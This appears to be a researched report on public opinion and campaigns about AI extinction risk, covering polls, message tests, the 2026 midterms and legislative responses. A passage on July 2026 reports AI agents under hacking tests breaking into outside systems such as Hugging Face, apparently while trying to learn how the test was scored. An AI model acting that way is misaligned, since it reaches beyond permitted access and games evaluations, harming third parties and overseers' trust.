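| Parents' groups | Parents RISE!, Blessed Mother Family Foundation | No emotional manipulation of children, and tests of chatbots for suicide risk |
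| Conservatives | Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Institute for Family Studies | Defence of the family, free speech and religious practice |
| Progressives | Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen, Ralph Nader | Limits on monopolies, and legal liability for companies |

The coalition repeated October's demand to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The principles don't mention the word "extinction". They present superintelligence as one part of a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions and then in most jobs. This framing brought in people who had disliked earlier campaigns. Moshe Vardi, who had reluctantly signed the pause letter, endorsed the declaration, as did Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the AI companies.

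The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles. In a separate statement, it asked for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a role for workers in AI research, none of which the shared text contains. It did not mention superintelligence. It stressed the technology's limitations and said that AI does not supersede the knowledge and hands-on work that many jobs need, a view close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about where AI is heading.

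Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies instead accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. Project Liberty Institute, which also endorsed the text, thought the provisions on liability and competition needed more work before they could become policy. These allies could agree on a list of 33 items partly because nobody had to rank them, as a legislator with time for only one bill would have to.

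The coalition reported 908 individual endorsers and 313 organisations. Many of the organisations are small businesses, and the list names several of them twice. The large unions and church bodies matter more because they can reach millions of members who do not follow AI news. But a leader's endorsement does not show that members agree with it or have discussed it.

The Future of Life Institute also paid for a poll on the principles. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that 80% of 1,004 likely voters preferred a vision of AI in which humans stay in charge, children and privacy are safe, and companies answer for harm, while 10% preferred one in which progress moves fast and markets decide. A voter who cared only about children's safety would choose the first, so the result reveals little about support for any single principle. The institute did at least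 give less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which included questions about fictional politicians.

### Which messages people said would move them

Expressing support in a poll takes little effort, but campaigners need people who will act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would make Americans more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed these to 1,063 people recruited through online panels.

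Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. A typical respondent saw each message three or four times, alongside different messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message top marks, which FLI's separate ratings allowed. A score of zero means that people picked a message as most and least compelling about equally often.

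Jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while inequality, mental health and existential risk ranked lowest, with existential risk last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. But respondents aged 18 to 24 were less hostile to it and ranked it fourth of six, so the claim in the abstract that it came last "across all demographics" is too strong.

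#### Why jobs and children did well

Trippenbach and colleagues think jobs came first because rising living costs in America made the loss of work feel immediate. In an earlier survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on employment and 60% about its effect on relationships. Children's safety appeals to voters of both parties. Focus group members kept bringing up two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Scores for the three messages about children also varied least, so the subject seems to work however a campaigner words it.

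The same focus groups gave a reason to doubt the result for jobs. Participants cared about their work but rarely connected the danger to politics, because many thought retraining was their own responsibility. Someone who finds a message about jobs the most compelling of four may respond by retraining instead of contacting Congress.

#### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the failure of existential risk:

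- People avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make them defend their existing view of the world, so a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch their attention and then cause them to dismiss the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic.
- People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

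The researchers took all three from studies of other subjects and admit that they have no direct evidence for them in the case of AI. Their own results fit the first one badly. A child's suicide and a weapon of mass destruction are both painful reminders of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk.

The third explanation fits better, though it does not easily account for nuclear war, which also lies outside most people's experience. The researchers discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack that affected public opinion, and argue that its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is plausible, but it does not explain why, in the 2024 British survey by Rethink Priorities, 25% named asteroids or other cosmic events among the most likely causes of extinction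 and only 9% named AI.

Embarrassment may be another barrier. In a 2023 YouGov poll that listed AI among the possible causes, 17% chose it, almost twice the share who named it unprompted the following year. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people find the idea plausible only once someone else raises it, and that others may think of it but fear looking silly. If the second group is large, hearing about superintelligence from a trusted union or pastor could matter more than how the message is worded.

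#### How far to trust the test

The test measured which message people judged most compelling, not whether any message led them to sign a petition or contact anyone. The scores also only compare the messages with one another. Existential risk came last of six but may still have persuaded many people, which the test could not show without a control group that saw no message.

Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One message about mental health, in which a speaker recalls an AI therapist that made them doubt reality, did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better writing about extinction might also have raised that theme's score, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

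All four researchers have ties to campaigning or policy work. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for parts of the public that campaigners can mobilise on AI and later endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Jai Bhambra works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write as members of the AI safety community who were themselves moved to act by warnings of extinction, the message their result goes against. But they had already argued for focusing on nearby harms, and they present the test as confirming that argument.

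### An evening at Harvard

Blunt talk of extinction worked better with an audience that came to hear it. On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke about his book at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of audience questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

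For the main question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That overstates the change, because a median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer.

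| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Estimates rose most among people who had heard least about the subject before. All the groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain the newcomers' larger rise. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, although they had heard only about an hour of discussion. Only two experts changed their minds, which is too few to support a conclusion. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have responded more to the counterarguments, such as the possibility that training on human writing helps AI systems interpret human values.

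The audience was unusual in having chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll. The event shows that some interested newcomers find the argument persuasive, but not how people with no prior interest would respond to an advertisement.

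There was also no control group, such as people who answered the survey twice but heard a talk on another subject or by a critic of Soares. Some respondents may have raised their estimates because they had just listened to a speaker who plainly hoped they would. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. The speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results.

The Existential Risk Observatory has used a similar before-and-after method to test news articles and videos. This method has the same problem, because someone who has just watched a video about AI can name AI as a cause of extinction without believing it. A second interview some weeks later would help show whether people had changed their minds or were only repeating what they had just seen. Neither Kestin and Soares nor Trippenbach and colleagues conducted second interviews.

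### Believing in extinction without making it a priority

Even lasting persuasion might not change how people vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), published by the American magazine The Argument, reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

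Of 100 typical voters, 27 call extinction likely, and 25 of those 27 do not rank AI highly, which leaves 2 who do. Six of the 100 rank AI highly, so the other 4 must be among the 73 who do not call extinction likely.

| Out of 100 voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

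About 7.4% of those who expected extinction ranked AI highly, compared with 5.5% of the rest. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make people only slightly more likely to treat it as a leading political issue.

Even that small difference may not be real, because The Argument published only whole percentages. A reported 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%. If the true values were 26.5% and 25.5%, only 1 voter in 100 would both hold the belief and rank AI highly. That is 3.8% of believers, against at least 6.1% of everyone else, which would reverse the difference. If the true values were 27.5% and 24.5%, the overlap would be 3 in 100, or 10.9% of believers, against less than 5% of everyone else. The 2 in the table also represents only about 60 people, so chance adds more uncertainty.

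The large number in the table is much more reliable, because under any possible rounding, between 89% and 96% of the voters who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues. "Don't care" is still too harsh a description of them, because a voter may rank AI third, after the cost of living and health care, or believe that no politician can do anything about it.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compared AI with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue.

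This fits the case for starting with nearby harms but does not prove it. A fair test would repeat the calculation for voters who expect mass unemployment. If they also rarely rank AI in their top two, a campaign about jobs has the same problem as a campaign about extinction.

### Nearby harms first, or extinction first

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a campaign should begin with jobs, children and relationships, and then connect these concerns to wider regulation. MIRI wants to state the extinction argument plainly. The two groups disagree about how to reach people, what honesty requires and which laws would follow.

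*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller and brought its co-author Nate Soares an appearance on Steve Bannon's podcast and a lecture at Harvard. But Trippenbach and colleagues found little sign that three years of warnings about extinction had produced a movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until August 2025, when they rose after news coverage of Adam Raine's suicide. The researchers concede that search data are volatile and that a burst of searches may have no lasting effect.

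The evidence therefore suggests that nearby harms work better with people who have not sought out the subject, while the plain argument can persuade people willing to listen for an hour. A campaign could use both, since Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction does not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The order may still matter, though neither study tested it. A parent who joins over chatbots may later listen to an argument about superintelligence, but might have left if the campaign had started by saying that everyone will die.

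The best argument for MIRI's approach is that it is honest. A campaigner who privately fears extinction but talks about jobs because focus groups liked it is hiding her main reason, and allies who discover this may feel used. Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend vivid stories "regardless of how common they may be", knowing that such stories make people overestimate how often the harm occurs. The stories are true and the harms are serious, but this tactic deliberately uses a known bias. Officials who later learned the harm was rarer than they had believed would have reason to distrust the whole campaign.

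Plain speaking can also give an inaccurate picture of expert opinion. Yudkowsky and Soares sincerely believe that "everyone dies", but in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%, and the average was 16%. An honest speaker who shares their view can give her own estimate and add that most researchers give a far lower one. She can also campaign honestly about children's safety if she says that she fears something worse.

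It is hardest to tell which policies each approach builds support for. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over suicides will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protections, and that governments can later use the same tools against catastrophic risks. They compare this with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting agenda. An agency that can already order a company to test whether its chatbot encourages self-harm would need less new law to order a test of whether it resists shutdown.

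The researchers admit that the process could stop early. Lawmakers might impose age limits on chatbots, announce that they had dealt with AI and move on. An age limit would not stop a company from training a superintelligence for adults or for its own laboratories. The unions' demands have the same weakness, because a collective agreement can protect jobs at a studio without affecting what an AI company builds. If extinction is the main danger, a campaign could win all of these measures without preventing it.

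An extinction campaign leads more directly to a prohibition, and the public seems willing to support one. In FLI's February 2026 poll, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Slightly more, 73%, preferred strong protection of children and relationships from AI, but the difference is within the poll's margin of error of 4.7 points. If these answers are reliable, campaigners can win approval for a ban without raising jobs or children, though they may need those issues to make voters care enough to insist on it.

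Nobody has tested whether that transfer happens. Researchers could randomly assign people to hear about AI's risks to children, its effect on jobs, the risk of extinction, or a topic unrelated to AI, then ask them a month later whether they had contacted a representative and what they had asked for. If the people who heard about children asked only for age limits, the case for starting with nearby harms would be much weaker, even if that group had contacted representatives the most.

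## July to December 2026: incidents, warnings from inside the companies and an election

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside computer systems during tests. This gave campaigners real examples, where before they could only describe what an AI system might do if it escaped its makers' control. In September employees and executives of AI companies called for slower development, and pollsters repeatedly asked the public about the survival of humanity. AI was also an issue in the US midterm elections of 3 November, though mainly because of data centres, the buildings that house the computers it runs on.

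### From the July break-ins to Amodei's essay

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. None of these systems was a superintelligence, but they had attacked real organisations that the tests were not supposed to involve.

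Employees of AI companies then published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that several current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone. One of them put the chance that AI would destroy humanity above 10%, according to the Romanian news site Digi24. At a protest outside the European Parliament, Didier Coeurnelle of PauseAI Belgium said that nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of blowing up.

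On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him within days. Amodei's request was more concrete than the extinction statement he and Altman had signed in 2023, which committed them to nothing specific, but he was still asking for AI development to slow down, not stop.

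President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". In Digi24's view, this ended any chance of a quick deal between the parties. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, also played down the danger. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, took the warnings seriously and invited the leading laboratories to talks.

The warnings continued into December. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thought superintelligence was coming soon and urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI if it improved itself without restriction, as Good had described sixty years earlier.

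### What people told pollsters

The research firm Public First began a poll for the news organisation Politico the day after Amodei's essay appeared. From 13 to 15 September it questioned more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian-language outlet, gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points for each country.

Respondents could say that AI was already good enough and its development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because it would bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and support for continuing ranged from 31% to 40%. Digi24 overstated the result by writing that a majority of adults in these countries wanted a pause. Even the British figure, 50.8% before rounding, is within the margin of error of 50%.

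Public First also asked about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. In each country, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. The American results, which The Blaze reports for 2,064 adults, show how much opinion varied by party.

| Answer | All Americans | Trump voters in 2024 | Harris voters in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
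| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue development | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know whether to pause | 22% | 16% | 13% |

The two groups of voters differed less about the most extreme answer than about what to do. The first three rows add up to 63% of Americans who saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, while 48% chose a pause. So at least 15 Americans in 100 saw that much risk and still did not choose a pause. In the last row, both groups of voters were less often unsure than Americans as a whole, so more than 22% of those who had voted for neither candidate must have been unsure.

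Three other American polls followed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted development to slow down rather than stop. They were also optimistic about what AI could do for science.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were "very concerned" and 35% who were "somewhat concerned". The words "could potentially" cover even a remote danger, and "concerned" is as vague as it was in the polls of 2023. The 38% who were "very concerned" are better evidence of strong worry than the 73%.

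Asked which concerned them more, 52% of the same respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Most specialist argument about superintelligence concerns the second danger, so even a very worried public may have had a different danger in mind.

In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Eight in ten respondents wanted AI kept under human control. People in both parties were concerned about jobs, and few trusted either party to manage the technology.

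### Pause, stop or slow down

Public First and Quinnipiac asked Americans about the pace of AI development within about two weeks of each other, and their results could support opposite headlines. Public First asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, while Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down.

| Out of 100 Americans | Public First | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development | 48 (pause) | 30 (stop until safety can be evaluated) |
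| Slow down | not offered | 47 |
| All other answers | 53 | 23 |

The Public First column adds up to 101 because of rounding.

Suppose the same 100 people had answered both questions, and that all 30 who wanted to stop would have chosen a pause but none of the 23 would have. The other 18 people in favour of a pause must then have come from the 47 who preferred to slow down. The remaining 29 wanted slower development but, without that option, would have had to choose "continue" or say they did not know.

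The two polls surveyed different people, and their questions differed in other ways too. Public First's pause came with the claim that AI was already good enough, which someone frightened of AI could still reject. Quinnipiac's "stop" came with the condition that someone evaluate the systems' safety, which a company might claim to have met within months. The example therefore cannot measure how many people would switch, but it does show how support for a halt could be 48% in one poll and 30% in another without anyone changing their mind.

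Seventy-seven percent of Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, but only 30% want them to stop. A campaigner could accurately cite just the first figure and a company just the second, but each should report the two together. In FLI's February poll, 69% agreed with a conditional ban on superintelligence, far more than chose a halt in either September poll, but FLI asked only whether people agreed with that one proposal.

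Slowing down probably did so well because most people don't reject AI itself. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked who should read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a person. Of those asked, 81% chose a combination of AI and a human, and 14% chose only the human. Slower development may have seemed a similar compromise, and it may also have been familiar because Amodei had just asked for it.

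### The November election

In a November poll of voters, 23% called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the network's exit poll. The two figures may come from one question in which "crucial" was the strongest answer, since CBS News uses both terms for other issues. For the exit poll, interviewers questioned thousands of voters at polling places on election day and during the weeks before it.

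The 23% is not comparable with the 6% of voters who put AI among their two most important issues in June, because the two surveys measured different things.

| | June | November |
|---|---|---|
| What voters did | Chose their two most important issues | Judged how much an issue mattered to their vote |
| Issue | AI | AI and data centres |
| Who answered | 3,008 registered voters | People who voted |

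Ray, a hypothetical voter in Ohio, held the same views in June and November. He cares most about the cost of living, then corruption, then a data centre planned near his house, which he expects to raise his electricity bill. In June he could name only two issues, so he was among the 94% who left AI out, but in November he could call all three crucial, which put him among the 23% even if he had never thought about superintelligence.

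The samples also differ. Many registered voters do not vote in midterm elections, and those who do may care more about politics in general. Any of these three changes could move the figure by several points, and their effects cannot be subtracted from the total.

Polls that made voters choose one issue are better evidence of their priorities. In the early exit polls reported by CBS News (2026), the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, had the same two issues at the top. Most voters chose one or the other, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

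A July poll put an even lower limit on the share of voters whose top issue could have been AI. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) surveyed 1,100 likely voters on 19 and 20 July, a few days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. For 84% of them, the top issue was the economy, immigration, health care or threats to democracy, so AI was the top issue for at most 16%, and probably far fewer.

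#### Data centres as a local issue

Data centres gave candidates a part of AI they could promise to block. Large majorities nationally, and in every state with a close Senate race, opposed having one built in their community, and opposition was as strong in rural areas as in urban ones. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centres central to their campaigns.

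CBS News concludes that opposition to data centres benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted for them. That does not show that the issue won them votes. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre nearby but predominantly voted Republican, and some Democratic opponents would have voted Democratic anyway. In a separate analysis, CBS News (2026) attributes the result to voters' economic frustration and their rejection of Trump.

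Local opposition to data centres was partly about AI and partly about the buildings. People who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having them in their area, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. But the network had found earlier in the year that scepticism came from worries about the environment and resources, and protesters complained mainly of higher utility bills and noise. A company could meet many of these objections by building in a desert and generating its own power, and still train the same AI system.

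### Why attention rose when it did

The summer's break-ins, testimony from insiders, competition between the parties, and older worries about jobs and data centres could each explain the public attention to superintelligence. Poll questions repeated over time are the best way to test these explanations, but there are few of them.

| Question | 2023 | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
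| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac) | – | 56% | 70% | – |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity: liberals (YouGov) | 42% | – | – | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity: conservatives (YouGov) | 45% | – | – | 44% |

#### The break-ins

The first row barely changed between March and September, so the break-ins do not seem to have turned Americans against AI. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) had already reported in March that the share expecting more harm than good had grown by 11 points since the previous April. Many people also wanted more regulation before the summer. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities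 of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

Quinnipiac's question, however, asks about people's day-to-day lives, so the answers can leave out fears about future systems. A nurse who finds AI useful for her paperwork might have read about the Hugging Face attack and begun to fear what the next system would do, but her answer about daily life would stay the same.

The question in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* comes closer to that fear. Concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one among conservatives. But more than three years passed between the two surveys, so nobody can tell how much of the liberals' rise happened after July. The conservatives' figure also suggests that the break-ins alone were not enough to raise concern, because conservatives read about the same attacks. Trump's dismissal of the warnings may have reassured them.

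#### The insiders' testimony

The timing of the polls suggests that the insiders' warnings, rather than the break-ins, prompted them. The break-ins became public in July, but the burst of polling came in September. On 10 September YouGov asked British adults whether AI "ending all human life" was a realistic prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Public First, CBS News and The Economist's weekly poll all surveyed people within the next eleven days. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links its polling to that week's warnings. Pollsters and editors choose questions from the news, so this is good evidence that the warnings set the agenda, but much weaker evidence that they changed anyone's opinion.

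People tended to believe the warnings. When Public First asked whether laboratory staff really feared that AI would kill everyone or were making a marketing move, more people in all six countries thought the staff were sincere. Trump voters suspected marketing more often than Harris voters did. In Quinnipiac's poll, though, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two results are compatible, since one concerns staff and the other their bosses. People may also find it easier to believe someone who criticises her own company's product.

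The effects of the testimony and the break-ins are hard to separate. Quinnipiac introduced its results with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which refers to both. Employees had warned of extinction in earlier years with much less effect, but in September they could point to the break-ins. This fits Kingdon's account of agenda-setting, because the break-ins came first and Amodei and the employees supplied a proposal two months later.

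#### Party competition

By September, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. In a YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). In 2023, conservatives had been slightly more concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity, so the partisan pattern on that question is new.

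Party competition explains who was worried better than it explains why the issue drew attention. Competition between American parties cannot explain the demand for a pause in Spain or Canada, and caution about AI mostly crossed party lines in Europe and Canada, according to Digi24. Even in the United States, 44% of Trump's voters chose a pause after he had dismissed guardrails for AI. Nearly half of them also thought the country should not fall behind in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In Britain and Canada, 53% would accept falling behind for the sake of safety.

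#### Jobs and data centres

Expectations about jobs fit the longer trend. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and the harm-or-good figure rose over the same period. The two increases may have different causes, but both came before the break-ins. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May, most people, young and old, also expected fewer jobs (CBS News, 2026). Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI have cooled after two years of improvement. Young adults' views changed most, including their expectations about jobs.

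Most likely, worry about jobs had already given many Americans a low opinion of AI, the insiders' warnings then drew attention to extinction because the break-ins had made them easier to believe, and data centres gave voters a local decision to fight over. The repeated questions best support the part about jobs, but no sudden loss of jobs explains why superintelligence filled the news in September, and a data centre planned in Ohio does not explain why a person in France would fear for humanity.

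### "Super intelligence" as an official word

In the same weeks, "superintelligence" acquired a second meaning, as Trump's new name for AI in general. Walker (2026) reported on 22 September, in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, that Trump wanted official documents to use the name. Trump signed an executive order to that effect later that month, after a White House lunch with industry leaders. He had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake.

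The US government has adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI, as reported, but not everyone in government uses it. The order covers the executive branch's correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, but does not change the laws Congress has passed, which still refer to artificial intelligence. In early December Giella found that some federal agencies were still using "AI", although Trump had called anyone who did not use the new term "the enemy".

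The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever existing federal law means by artificial intelligence, according to the text quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so a program that recommends films would count. The order's use of the term therefore does not imply that superintelligence in the specialists' sense has arrived. The order also calls for the president's science adviser to draft a new definition for Congress, so the official meaning could change again.

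Specialists objected that the name exaggerates what present systems can do. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out that the word already had a technical meaning. In The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called the change "just marketing" and said developers had every reason to want such a name. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics, doubted that the public would adopt it.

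If people do take it up, old survey questions will no longer measure the same opinion. Someone who agreed in February that governments should prohibit superintelligence probably pictured a future machine that exceeds human abilities. By December the same question might make her think of the chatbot she uses for recipes, and she might oppose the ban even though her view of the future machine hasn't changed. Another respondent might think the president had announced that the dangerous machine already existed, and support a ban more strongly.

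Some people might also approve of "super intelligence" because Trump likes the name, or object for the same reason, and a poll would record this as an opinion about AI. To measure the effect, a pollster could give half the sample the word and the other half only a description of what it means to specialists. Until someone does this, a change in answers to questions containing the word is poor evidence of a change in opinion. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey is easier to repeat because it told people what "superhuman AI" meant.

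Awareness will also be harder to measure. Millions of people may now hear the word "superintelligence" at a press conference, or from a child who has entered the White House's super intelligence competition, without learning why anyone thought it might be dangerous. All of them would count as aware if a survey asked "Have you heard of superintelligence?" The Existential Risk Observatory's open question about the causes of human extinction would count only those who connected AI with that danger.

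### People and countries the polls left out

All six countries in Public First's survey are rich Western democracies, and the other polls from September to November covered only Britain or the United States. None covered India, Africa, Latin America or China, which develops advanced AI and competes with the United States. A survey in any of those places would need the same wording, carefully translated, for its results to be comparable, since adding one option changed the apparent support for a halt in America.

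The election polls also left out Americans who did not vote. Young adults had cooled towards AI more than any other group in Gallup's survey, but only about one midterm voter in ten was under 30, according to Boston 25 News.

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, thinks even the people Public First reached were poorly placed to judge. In every country except Spain, at least a third of them had rarely or never used AI. He calls the result a typical technology panic: people have heard frightening stories but haven't yet felt the benefits, and he expects that to change as they gain experience. His point is reasonable for present systems, but using a chatbot teaches people little about whether engineers could control a far more capable machine. Some of the loudest warnings also came from people who build AI.

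More importantly, none of these surveys gave people time to think, opposing arguments to study, an expert to question or a chance to discuss the matter with anyone else. Denise, the invented bus driver in Hull, could have told an interviewer in September that AI posed a moderate risk to humanity and that its development should pause, without having heard one good argument against either answer.

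## How the argument reached lawmakers, 2023 to 2026

Lawmakers heard about superintelligence from experts who spoke to them directly, from campaigners and lobbyists, and from voters. The experts got the fastest response. The head of the United Nations replied to the extinction statement within two weeks, and Britain held an international summit five months after it was published, but neither action legally required companies to do anything. By December 2026 the US Congress had several bills on advanced AI before it, including one to ban superintelligence, but had passed none.

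### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps towards governing AI internationally less than two weeks after the extinction statement of 30 May 2023, and presented them as a response to it. He said that the alarm was loudest from the developers themselves and that "we must take those warnings seriously". Fisher and Severini object that he treated the statement as the shared view of experts, even though experts disagreed about whether AI would transform society at all.

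Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on 24 May, six days before they signed the statement. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. His interest therefore predated the statement, though the statement gave him a public reason to act.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Guterres, Elon Musk, US Vice-President Kamala Harris and Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission attended, and China sent a vice-minister. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it set no limits on them. Britain also launched an institute to test such models, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to let governments examine new models before release.

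President Biden, President Macron of France and Chancellor Scholz of Germany stayed away from the summit, but the absence of people who could speak for workers mattered more for public debate. Some charities and research institutes attended, but the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, joined more than 100 organisations and individuals in signing an open letter. They complained that the summit was closed and marginalised the workers and communities AI would affect most.

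Officials who listened to experts did not necessarily believe them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified to Congress in September 2024. According to Fisher and Severini, she said people in public and policy discussions often treated artificial general intelligence as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at the big companies were seriously trying to build it. This is one witness's impression, but she had inside experience of both the companies and Washington, and she spoke 16 months after the extinction statement.

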